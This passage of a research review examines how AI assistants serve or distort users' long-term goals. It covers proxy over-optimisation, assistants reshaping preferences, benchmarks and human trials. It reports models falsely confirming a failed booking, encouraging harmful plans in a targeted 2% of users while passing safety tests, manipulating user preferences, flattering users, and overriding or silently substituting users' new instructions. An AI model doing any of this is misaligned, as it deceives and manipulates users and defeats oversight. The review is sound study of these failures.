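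This proof needs some generous assumptions. The machine must not waste anything, because if it might destroy a great deal of friendship for a trivial gain in savings, it is best switched off immediately, and then it brings no benefit. It must also leave Ruth free to change the target, and she must see and correctly judge how every part of her life is going. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the limits of human rationality to later work.

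An assistant could also be unsure whether its target is complete. Suppose it assigns probability π to friendship mattering to Ruth as much as saving does, and probability 1 − π to friendship not mattering to her at all. It then maximises ln(s) + π ln(f), which gives s = 10 / (1 + π).

| Assistant's probability that friendship matters | Hours on saving | Ruth's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7 | 3.10 |
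| 25% | 8.0 | 2.77 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 2.11 |

If the assistant has a fair amount of doubt about her objective, she gets most of the way to the best outcome, but if it has only a 10% suspicion, she is worse off than with no assistant. The assistant gives zero probability to a value it has never considered, so it does nothing to protect that value. If the doubt is mistaken, a user who really did want to put everything into saving would get 6.7 hours instead of ten. The obvious way to reduce doubt is to ask the user, but every question takes up some of the attention that the assistant was supposed to save. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several methods for choosing questions or comparisons that reveal a person's objective.

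The same overview groups proposals to limit how hard a system optimises. One, published by Jessica Taylor in 2016, has the system choose at random from the better end of what people ordinarily do, instead of picking the extreme. Suppose people like Ruth spend between one and six hours a week on saving, with every amount equally common. An assistant that picks from the top tenth chooses between 5.5 and 6 hours, where her welfare is at least 3.18. This works because most people's habits already reflect what the target omits. Where ordinary behaviour is bad, as it may well be with pensions, the assistant will copy much of the mistake, and it will never find an unusually good plan.

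### Inferring wants from behaviour

So far, somebody has given the assistant its target. The assistant may instead infer one from what Ruth does. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, showed that this can fail even when a company only wants its users to be happy. They compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping he would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right.

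Their model is about media platforms, but it fits an assistant that shows Ruth one shopping suggestion after another. It divides her into an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each suggestion, the impulsive side moves on to the next with probability p, without asking whether it is time to stop. The thoughtful side values each suggestion at v while it is still interested, and stays interested after each one with probability q. Each suggestion also takes time that she could have spent on something else, worth 1. On average:

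suggestions viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − 1) / (1 − q) − p / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the scrolling Ruth wants to do. The second covers the scrolling she does on impulse alone after she has had enough. Here is what happens if v is 2.

| Version of the suggestions | q | p | Viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| More useful | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
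| More tempting | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 | 3 |
| Much more tempting | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| As tempting as she will bear | 0.75 | 0.80 | 8 | 0 |

Ruth views five suggestions on average whether the company makes them more useful or more tempting. She gains from the first change and loses from the second, but the company can't tell which has happened from the length of her sessions. If it takes longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction, it will keep making the suggestions more tempting until she views eight and gets nothing out of them. If it goes any further, she stops using the feature altogether. This baffles the company, because her long sessions had made her look like its most enthusiastic user.

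Temptation isn't always bad. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider material that becomes more valuable as it becomes more tempting, and with such material, longer sessions at first mean a happier user. Working for the user instead of the platform doesn't help much. They point out that a browser plug-in that reorders a feed for its user has the same difficulty if it can only go on behaviour.

A personal assistant can at least ask users how much they wanted to see. If Ruth says she wanted to see four suggestions and she saw seven, the difference of three is p / (1 − p), so p is 0.75. Such answers are much scarcer than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them mainly to find out where behaviour can be trusted as a guide. They warn against just minimising the time that people regret, because someone who never opens the app regrets none. The assistant can also pause its suggestions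 briefly. If Ruth tends to leave when it does, impulse was probably keeping her there, but the pauses also needlessly interrupt people who were enjoying themselves.

The model also complicates the advice to offer a user several plans and let her choose. In one version, the impulsive side seizes any plan that appeals to it before the thoughtful side can compare them all. If each plan has a 20% chance of tempting Ruth's impulsive side, the chance that at least one does is 49% with three plans and 67% with five. But more plans also give her thoughtful side something better to pick when it is in charge, so the best number depends on the plans.

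All of this assumes that the thoughtful side's preferences are Ruth's real ones, an assumption Kleinberg and colleagues state openly. Anyone who agrees with Sugden that the planning self has no special authority can accept the algebra and still deny that "net benefit" measures how well Ruth is doing.

### When the measure becomes the goal

Reviews and surveys work only if Ruth's judgement stays independent of the target. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how a person can lose that independence. She starts with values that are rich or only half formed. She then encounters a simplified version of them in her surroundings, usually a number, and it comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it to her own life.

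Nguyen's opening example is a couple on a long-planned European holiday who skipped the opera with a friend because it involved too few steps for their Fitbits. A better-documented case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied online discussions among people applying to American law schools. Before *US News* began ranking the schools, applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most seemed to assume the aim was to get into the highest-ranked school. The schools also chased the rankings because they risked losing donations and applications, but many of the students seemed to care about rank for its own sake.

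An assistant that reports Ruth's savings every Friday could do something similar. If she begins to judge her weeks by s alone, she will think her life improved at every step from two hours to nine. She will approve the target at each review, so frequent updating will fail even though she does it faithfully.

Ruth may not notice any change in her values. In what Nguyen calls "application capture", people still describe their values as they always did but use the metric to decide whether they are living up to them. Ruth would say, truthfully, that friendship matters to her, and would still call November a good month because she hit her savings goal. Asking whether she cares about her friends wouldn't reveal this, though asking when she last saw Tom might.

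Nguyen does not object to using a proxy as long as the user stays in control of it. Someone can aim at a step count for a few months, then ask whether she feels better in her body, and drop the step count if she doesn't. An assistant could prompt this review and hide the figures until she has answered. But people buy trackers because a clear score motivates them, and a score they regularly question probably motivates them less. Nguyen also sees a loss even when the metric is good, because "we buy our values off the rack" and so stop adjusting them to our own experience. The argument rests on philosophical analysis and case studies, so it can't be used to estimate how many users of a savings tracker end up like the couple with the Fitbits.

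### When the assistant can change what its user wants

Value capture may happen without anyone intending it. For a system that plans ahead, the easiest way to satisfy its user might be to change what she wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a framework for this possibility in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of automated decisions. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of what each action leads to, and a reward for every step. The goal is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. They replace the single reward function with a family of them, one for each "cognitive state" θ the person might be in. θ covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person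 judges events. Each action can now change θ as well as the world, and Ruth may score the same event differently once her θ has changed. If no policy is best by the standards of every version of Ruth that could result, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to decide which version's standards to use.

Suppose Ruth wants to publish a novel. Success would be worth 10 to her, and she has a 20% chance of succeeding. Her assistant could persuade her to pursue a promotion at work instead, which she has a 90% chance of getting. The promotion is worth 2 to her now, but would be worth 8 once the assistant had persuaded her. Assume for simplicity that she would still value a published novel at 10.

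| Standard | Leave her alone | Talk her round | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she is now | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | Leave her alone |
| Ruth after the change | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | Talk her round |

Both calculations are correct, and each version of Ruth would be right to say that the assistant served her badly if it followed the other. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that people whose values change should act on a weighted combination of what their past, present and future selves value. Under such a combination, talking Ruth round scores higher once the changed Ruth's standard gets more than about 4% of the weight, because the changed Ruth gains so much. An assistant that gives real weight to what its user's possible future selves value therefore has a strong reason to create selves that are easy to please.

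Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. The table applies them to the novel, assuming that Ruth's change of heart comes before either result.

| Objective | Whose standard counts | What the assistant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ruth's at each moment | Talks her round | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Ruth's at the end | Talks her round | Ignores all her earlier objections |
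| Initial reward | Ruth's at the start | Leaves her alone | Locks in old aims |
| Natural shifts | The one she would have had without the assistant | Leaves her alone, if she would have kept her ambition | Rules out helping her improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ruth's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Leaves her alone | Often permits almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Ruth's, for the next step only | Whatever suits her tonight | Misses delayed harm |
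| Privileged reward | Whichever one the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to choose |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of Ruth must agree | Leaves her alone | Often permits nothing |

They argue that the objectives in common use are among the riskier ones. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks come closest to real-time reward. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come closest to final reward, which gives a system an incentive to win over the rater by any means that works, including flattery. These comparisons are simplified and show only what training rewards. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model learns to exploit it.

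Even initial reward, which seems the safe choice, can give the assistant a reason to alter Ruth. If her chance of publishing the novel were 15%, leaving her alone would be worth only 1.5 by her initial values and the promotion would still be worth 1.8, so the assistant would persuade her towards the promotion. Carroll and colleagues give another example, adapted from Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this initial aim coaxes him into poetry and keeps coaxing him after he comes to hate it.

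A shorter planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it cannot account for the trust it loses later. But a longer horizon can give a system more reason to change people's preferences. Suppose persuading Ruth takes a few tense conversations that lower her satisfaction by 20 units, after which she is one unit happier every week. A system that plans four weeks ahead will leave her alone, while one that plans thirty weeks ahead will try to persuade her. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for people with two possible sets of preferences. If the changed person's long-run average reward is higher by any margin, a system maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon will bring the change about. This is worrying for software that people may keep for decades.

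They propose their own rule, unambiguous desirability, which lets the assistant influence Ruth only if every version of her would prefer the result to having no assistant. If the chance of publication is 20%, the present Ruth would lose 0.2, so the assistant must not influence her. If the chance is 15%, both versions gain, so it may. The rule is so cautious that in several of their examples it only permits the assistant to do nothing, and they suggest that in such cases designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

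The rule also ignores how the assistant influences Ruth, which most people would care about. In the 15% case, the arithmetic is the same whether the assistant gives her an honest account of her prospects or convinces her that she has no talent. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no explicit way to represent a person's objection to the influence itself. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes some way towards this by representing how an assistant presents information, frames options and asks for input separately from its actions, so that designers can trace which of them changed the person. It also treats the person's preferences as something an assistant can observe only indirectly, whereas Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows them all. If the designer doesn't know them all, an assistant could break the rule of unambiguous desirability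 by misjudging what the other Ruths would think.

### Holding people to who they were

An assistant can avoid reshaping Ruth and still do harm by holding her to what she wanted at 32. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), all of Google DeepMind, modelled this opposite error in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*.

The model tracks three things. V is what Ruth values now. M is her assistant's picture of what she values. E is the set of values that would suit her circumstances, which change as she ages and as society changes around her. In each period:

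change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Ruth learns from experience at rate w, and the assistant updates its picture of her at rate λ. The coefficient α measures how strongly the assistant pulls her back towards that picture, for instance by suggesting what she used to like and reminding her of what she used to say.

Suppose circumstances drift steadily at speed d, and Ruth and her assistant have both settled into following at that speed. The assistant's picture closes only a fraction λ of its distance from Ruth in each period, so it has to trail her by d/λ. It therefore drags her backwards by αd/λ. To keep moving at speed d, she has to learn fast enough to make up for the drag, and in this model she learns faster only when she is further from the values that would suit her. The result is

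Ruth's lag behind her circumstances = (d / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With no pull from the assistant, the lag is d/w. The paper's default settings, with α and λ both at 0.1, double that lag. Raising α alone to 0.4 makes it five times d/w. Tomašev and colleagues prove that a stronger fixed pull always increases the total error under steady drift, so there is no ideal middle setting.

Ruth is unlikely to notice. In the model, people use an assistant less when its picture of them seems wrong, but they compare that picture with themselves, not with their circumstances. With the model's default settings and a steady drift, Ruth would still rely on the assistant more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and say flattery makes it harder to escape because it hides whatever mismatch remains.

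Sudden change is worse. In simulations, E moved a long way in a single step, as it might when a person is bereaved or loses a career. Weakly anchored users fell badly out of step but recovered fairly quickly, while strongly anchored users stayed out of step and kept using their assistants.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes being able to set new ones. This definition helps explain what these users have lost. An assistant that delivers everything Ruth wanted at 32 makes her better able to achieve her goals, but it may be weakening her ability to set new ones.

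Updating the picture faster shortens the lag, but it also makes the assistant more likely to mistake a bad Thursday for a change of heart, because the two look the same at first. If α is 0.4, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the lag from five times the unassisted level to twice that level. With λ at 0.1 and one update a week, the assistant's picture takes about seven weeks to absorb half of a lasting change. With λ at 0.5 it takes one week, but two skipped swims in a row remove three-quarters of the weight it gave to swimming. The assistant would then be treating the effects of Ruth's present bias as a change in her goals. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a related problem, that fast updating may make the system swing back and forth.

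They also try reducing the assistant's pull whenever its user falls out of step with her circumstances. This works in simulation, especially if the assistant also updates its picture of her faster. Without the faster updating, the assistant keeps its old picture and draws her back towards it once the pull returns. A real assistant couldn't directly measure the values that would suit Ruth's circumstances, so it would have to rely on a proxy, with the problems that proxies bring.

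E itself contains a bigger assumption, that the direction in which circumstances push people is the right one. Tomašev and colleagues concede that it may not be. If an assistant kept reminding Ruth of Tom while a controlling partner turned her against him, it would be protecting her, but in the equations its reminders count as drag.

### From equations to products

The results on over-optimisation and influence assume a system that persistently pursues a number, and it is far from clear that today's assistants do. A language model that reads "save for a home" in its notes may treat this as one consideration among many, forget it for weeks or pursue it too hard, and no theorem can predict which. None of these papers estimates its key quantities, such as α or p, from the records of a real assistant. Carroll and colleagues describe their examples as proofs that each objective can fail, but the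 examples do not show how often this happens.

The models understate the risk in one respect, because Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately assume a company that cares only about its users' welfare. Carroll and colleagues note that commercial pressure is a further reason for concern. In other respects the models overstate the risk. The ten-hour model includes only Ruth and her assistant, so it omits the influence of other people, such as Tom, who might call and ask where she has been.

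The arithmetic is more useful as a guide to what a trial should measure. A trial that followed Ruth only until she was saving for five hours a week would correctly show that the assistant had improved her life. A trial that recorded only her savings would show a greater success at nine hours.

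## Tests on AI models: do assistants keep to a user's long-term goals?

Researchers have begun to test what language models do when a user's goals and wishes conflict. In most of these tests, a second language model plays the user.

### Ten rounds of pushback

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, built the test closest to Ruth's evening. Their GoalPref-Bench has 250 scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with something they would prefer right now. In one, a user who needs to keep to a budget wants reasons to buy something. The language model GPT-4o wrote the scenarios, including facts the user doesn't know, such as what the goal will really cost.

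The model under test plays an adviser whose job is to help with the goal. Its instructions contain those facts, the reasons honest advice would help, and the reasons an agreeable answer is tempting, such as better reviews. A second copy plays the user, with instructions to truly want the goal but play down every difficulty and keep asking for a shortcut. They talk for ten rounds. After each round, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, compares the adviser's reply with its first reply and marks whether the adviser still supports the goal or now accommodates the preference.

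Kelley and Riedl ran three versions. In the plain version, the adviser gets no information about the user. In the second, it gets a short profile with details such as age, income and personality. In the third, the user also argues from personal experience, citing family, feelings and invented incidents.

They analysed the results with a logistic regression, whose coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability that the adviser gives way divided by the probability that it does not. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio, the number by which the odds are multiplied. The ranges below are calculated from the published standard errors.

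| Change | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more round of pushback | 0.35 | 1.42 | 1.34 to 1.51 |
| Adviser has a user profile | −0.04 | 0.96 | 0.64 to 1.45 |
| User argues from personal experience | 1.53 | 4.62 | 3.12 to 6.83 |

If the adviser has a 10% chance of giving way in the first round, nine more rounds multiply the odds by about 23, which raises the chance to 72%. If the user argues from personal experience, the chance is 34% in the first round. Personal arguments therefore have about the same effect as four extra rounds of ordinary persistence. The profile alone has no measurable effect.

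The ten-round test used only one model, Qwen3 235B, which played both parts. Telling the adviser why agreement was tempting may also have made it give way more. Some personal arguments are good reasons to change advice, but the grader might still count the change as giving way. For example, an adviser should change its advice about swimming if Ruth says that her shoulder hurts.

Kelley and Riedl got a more encouraging result when they tested nine models on a separate set of 250 questions from Reddit advice forums. Each model answered every question with and without a user profile, and the grader chose the reply that more readily accepted the user's framing of the problem. It chose the personalised reply only 26.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if profiles made no difference, so having a profile made the models more willing to challenge that framing. The personalised replies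 were usually also more sympathetic and more tentative.

Kelley and Riedl suggest that the contrast arises because a model acting as an adviser uses personal details to diagnose a problem, while one acting as a peer uses them to find common ground. This explanation fits the goal test poorly, because its instructions also told the model to act as an adviser. A simpler explanation is that nobody argued back in the Reddit test.

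### How patient are the models?

An assistant might also fail Ruth before any argument starts, if the model tends to choose quick rewards. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment started at 20 cents and fell by a cent each time, to 13. Each model had to name the first question at which it would choose to wait. The later the switch, the lower the implied discount factor over the three extra weeks, from up to 0.95 down to 0.62.

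The researchers then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and measured how far the average discount factor moved. The largest possible shift was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it. GPT-4o discounted later money more heavily when told to be future-oriented, the reverse of the intended effect. The answer format may partly explain this, since a more patient chooser has to give a lower number. No model's answers varied with the country it was told to imagine living in.

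The test measures only ordinary patience (δ in Laibson's formula), not present bias (β), because both payments are in the future and β reduces them equally. The payments are also only pennies, and a model's choice for itself may differ from its advice to a user.

For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to a chatbot about spending and investing. They adapted these messages to the finances of simulated people, sent them to GPT-5.2 and used a second model query to turn the replies into amounts. Then they simulated whole lifetimes in which people followed the advice every year.

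GPT-5.2's advice favoured long-term saving, if anything too strongly. Virtually all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, while many real respondents had little at any age. The model recommended spending too little in retirement, and advised people who had lost their jobs to cut back sharply even when they had enough cash to avoid it. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results. A more detailed message that asked the model to plan over a lifetime and act in the user's interest produced steadier spending.

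The model answered each query with no memory of earlier advice, and the simulated people never argued. Together with the GoalPref-Bench results, this suggests that a model's first answer may favour the long term and later answers may not, although nobody has tested GPT-5.2 over the ten rounds.

### When the user has changed direction

An assistant is right to resist pushback only if the user still wants the goal. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested for the opposite failure, in which an assistant's picture of a user, built from earlier exchanges, overrides a new instruction without the user's permission. Yang calls this relational schema lock-in. It may be a real-life counterpart of the backward pull in Tomašev and colleagues' equations.

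In the main experiment, a simulated executive spent ten rounds talking with the model about a past decision to remove a senior employee called Alex. The executive stood by the decision in one version, wavered in another and came to regret it in a third. The executive then asked for a message that went against the conversation: a letter offering Alex the job back in the first two versions, and an announcement ruling out Alex's return in the third. Yang ran each version 15 times on each of six models, for a total of 270 runs.

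In a second experiment, a founder discussed taking a company public, then decided during the conversation to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board.

| Model | Alex: message delivered (of 45) | Company: decision carried out (of 15) | Company: different decision written | Company: nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
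| GLM-5 | 34 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the company) | 45 | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| Total | 197 of 270 | 9 of 90 | 36 | 45 |

Models differed greatly in whether they let the executive change direction. Claude usually withheld the letter and asked what had changed, while Kimi tended to refuse outright. The conversation history caused this resistance. When Yang tested five of the models without it, they wrote all 130 messages requested. More than a third of the delivered messages contained changes nobody had asked for, most often an apology or a conciliatory phrase.

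The results for the founder were much worse. Only nine of the 90 replies told the board that the company would stay private. Another 36 were polished emails that announced the wrong decision, a pause or a delay.

Yang then tested whether people notice such a substitution, using 360 participants and a scripted assistant. Everyone first worked with the assistant on a letter promoting an investment, and later asked it for a letter cancelling that investment. When the assistant wrote what they had asked for, 53 of 60 people sent the letter. For another 60 people, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 sent it. Eleven of those 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. On average, the 60 people given the suspension letter saw no more effort by the assistant to change their minds than the first group did.

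However, their intentions were not very firm. Even when the assistant simply obeyed, 43% ended up preferring suspension. When it openly questioned the decision or asked permission to give its view, only 47% to 61% sent a letter, but every letter sent was the right one. Even a polite question can stop people from acting, so an assistant that checks with Ruth before every change of plan would have a drawback too.

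Users sometimes want an assistant to remember an old instruction. In one public report that Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete section, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. The earlier instruction acted as a small Ulysses contract, and without it the same refusal would have been lock-in.

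The executive gave no reason for the reversal, and Yang did not test whether an explanation would have helped. The histories also fitted into one long conversation, so the experiments do not show what happens with notes stored over months.

### What a long memory adds

*LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) simulated 2,000 people over periods of two to three years, with an average of 57 conversations each, and gave nine models the full record. The models scored 53% on average at reconstructing how a person's emotions had developed across related events, and 56% at updating their picture of someone when later conversations revised it. The conversations averaged about 30,000 tokens (word fragments), which such models can read in one go, so lack of space doesn't explain the errors. Connecting GPT-5-mini to search tools or to the memory systems Letta and Mem0 made it slightly to markedly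 worse at updating. Several of the models were small, cheap versions, so stronger ones might do better.

Other tests found similar weaknesses. *LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) used 1,200 scenarios from eight areas of life and found that models struggled with unstated intentions and long-term preferences. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested how four memory systems handled users' preferences about how an assistant should deal with them. Systems that searched stored notes rarely supplied the relevant preference when a decision depended on it. A file-based memory did better but led models to apply preferences in the wrong situations. Ruth's assistant might forget on Thursday that she wants encouragement to swim, or remember it and wrongly press her about Tom as well.

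These tests measure whether a model knows its user, and hardly any measure whether it protects the user's goals. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) comes closer, with questions such as whether a person's accumulated spending has exceeded a budget. But an assistant could correctly answer that it has and still make another purchase.

Good recall can even make advice worse by encouraging *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) gave models financial tasks with known answers. The models' performance fell only slightly or modestly when a user contradicted them, but most models failed when information about the user's preferences pointed to a wrong answer. This does not conflict with GoalPref-Bench, where user profiles did no harm, because those profiles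 described the user's background and personality and did not favour a particular answer.

*PersistBench* (2026) found the same tendency with stored opinions. Models often answer its objective questions by repeating strong views from the user's memory file. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also reports that memory systems can amplify sycophancy, though its test cases are deliberately difficult. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether a model uses, limits, updates or ignores a memory after finding it.

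Goals can also lose their influence as a task goes on. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) gave 18 models an investment mandate, ranging from protecting capital to aggressive growth, and had them trade in a simulated market. Some received regular reminders of the mandate. During crashes, the difference in behaviour between reminded and unreminded agents was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the simulation as in the first. Reminders helped agents with cautious mandates in calm markets but made those with aggressive mandates behave worse, so repeating Ruth's goals to her assistant may not make it keep to them.

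Simulations of running a business cover longer periods. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (March 2026), eleven models managed a company's finances, and only 16% of runs lasted the full 132 simulated months. Newer models have since appeared. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026), six agents ran coffee farms, roasters and shops for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. Skill at this kind of task would help an assistant manage Ruth's savings, but these simulations don't test how it handles changing goals, because the company's only goal is profit.

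### What training on approval can teach

Models may give in to users partly because of how developers train them. Once a model can produce fluent text, developers train it further on ratings of its replies. Users provide some of these ratings for free by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In an early experiment that showed how badly this can go, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on the approval of simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

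The model talked to these users, who approved or disapproved of its replies. Training then made the approved kinds of reply more likely and the others less likely, and the cycle repeated. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed, with an error that users could not see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage those plans.

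Because few real users would reward such replies, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users approving of harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

For example, suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement, while among susceptible users the figures are 20% and 90%.

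| What the model does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 80.2% |

Training for approval favours the third strategy, and a company watching the average would see only a small improvement. An assistant with years of notes would have more evidence about which users are susceptible.

The safeguards worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New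 York in such weather. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often didn't change after the harmful training, and they didn't change at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

The experiment involved no real users. It shows what approval training can do, which may differ from what it has done to any product. It also did not confirm the prediction from Carroll and colleagues' mathematical model that longer planning horizons make influencing users more attractive. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to increase the harm.

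### Rating advice after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots on two kinds of feedback. A simulated customer rated one chatbot's conversations as soon as they ended, and the other's only after a language model had simulated the result of the customer's decision. Under the second method, raising false hopes does not improve a chatbot's rating, because the simulated result does not depend on what the chatbot promised.

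Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots' replies on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot about products whose features they could not see. They rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the chatbot again. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price.

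| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought, so a provider that collected only the earlier ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

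This is strong evidence for delayed feedback in shopping, where a television either has 8K resolution or does not. It is harder to simulate what will happen if Ruth cancels forty dinners with Tom, and Liang and colleagues accept that more complicated situations will need more elaborate simulations. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for well-being, lists outcomes that would matter to Ruth, including less regret, steady progress towards goals and better relationships. These can take weeks or longer to appear.

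Hindsight ratings also don't solve the problem of an assistant changing what its user wants. Liang and colleagues assume in their theory that the customer's preferences stay the same. If an assistant has talked Ruth out of writing her novel and she now wants the promotion, she may sincerely give the assistant five out of five when she rates it later.

### Simulated users and automatic graders

A simulated user told to want a goal but resist the effort will do both for ten rounds, whereas a person like Ruth might lose interest after two, or be persuaded. Kelley and Riedl note that simulated characters also drift from their assigned roles in long conversations. *E2SIM* (2026) proposes simulated people whose goals and knowledge change with what happens to them, because simulated people otherwise tend to repeat the same routines. There is especially little evidence that simulated users behave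 like real ones when making financial decisions. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested such simulators in controlled or stable settings and largely neglected these decisions.

Some of these studies involved real people. Choukhmane and colleagues used messages that people had written, and Liang and colleagues' results from human participants confirmed those from simulated customers. That is a reason to trust simulations of simple purchases, but a weaker reason to trust simulations of a friendship.

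Language models also graded many of the replies. In GoalPref-Bench, OpenAI's models wrote the scenarios and marked the answers, so the same weaknesses may affect both. Yang had two models from different companies check the 197 delivered messages for unrequested changes. The models disagreed about 30 messages, and Yang decided those cases. Williams and colleagues found that graders recognised open encouragement of harm but could miss subtler steering, such as talking someone out of a trip.

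Even a perfect grader would need to know which answer is right, and the two tests define this differently. GoalPref-Bench counts keeping to the long-term goal as correct, because its scenarios say that the user truly wants it, while Yang counts following the latest instruction as correct. An assistant that always followed the latest instruction would pass Yang's test and fail GoalPref-Bench, and one that always kept to the original goal would do the reverse. A better test would include two users with the same history who send the same message at the same time, one because she is tired and the other because she has thought it over and no longer wants the goal.

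## Trials with people: help with long-term goals and influence on decisions

The longest trials with people tested bank accounts and pension plans that predate modern chatbots, but these do one job Ruth wants done, which is to protect her house fund from her later impulses. The AI trials were much shorter and tested chatbots that only talked. None let software move money or rearrange a calendar.

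### Accounts and pensions that hold people to a plan

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a bank account that works like a Ulysses contract by locking deposits until a date or balance the customer has chosen. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a Philippine bank, and a month later the bank offered the account to a random 710 of them. Of these, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings among all 710 had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group, which wasn't offered the account. Because that average includes those who declined, the account holders probably gained far more.

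Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to open the account, so some people know they need restraint and will accept it. But nearly three-quarters of those offered the account turned it down.

A gentler design attracted many more people. In *Save More Tomorrow*, Thaler and Benartzi (2004) proposed a pension plan whose members agree in advance to save part of each future pay rise. Their take-home pay never falls, and they stay in the plan until they reach a preset limit or choose to leave. At the first company to adopt it, 162 of the 207 employees offered the plan joined, and their saving rate rose from 3.5% of pay to 13.6% in just under four years (Benartzi and Thaler, 2013, *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis*). The delay suits people with present bias, because the sacrifice comes after they agree to it. The company did not assign employees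 at random, though, so some of the rise may have come from people who were going to save more anyway.

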